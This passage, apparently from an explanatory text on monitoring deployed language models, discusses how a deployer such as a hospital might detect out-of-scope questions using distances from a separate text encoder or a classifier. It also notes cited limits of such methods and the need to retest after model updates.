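The reference set is harder to choose for a language model. Developers rarely release the training data, which typically cover so much text that few questions would be unlike all of it. The organization that deploys the model, rather than the developer, often sets the scope. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about bills, a question about chest pain resembles text in the training data but is outside the scope. The training data would therefore be the wrong reference set even if the hospital had them.

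The hospital could instead use the questions on which it tested the assistant. If it can't access the model's hidden layers, as is the case with many commercial models, it would have to measure distances with a separate text encoder. These distances would probably separate questions about chest pain from questions about billing, but finer distinctions are harder. "How much does this drug cost?" and "How much of this drug can I take?" are both short questions about the same drug, yet only the first is in scope. A classifier trained on examples of allowed and forbidden questions may handle such cases better, but someone would have to label the examples.

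Recent results on text also call for caution, although they concern classifiers, not assistants. Peng and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and accuracy for text than for photographs, and Balachandran's tests, which included text, produced about twice as many false alarms as intended. Neither study tested whether distance can detect when people use an assistant for something its deployer didn't intend.

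Regulators are still working out what to require. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to monitor them after release.

A separate encoder also can't detect when a developer's update to the model behind the service makes the answers worse, because the questions and their distances stay the same. A deployer therefore has to repeat its labelled tests after each update, whatever the distances show.
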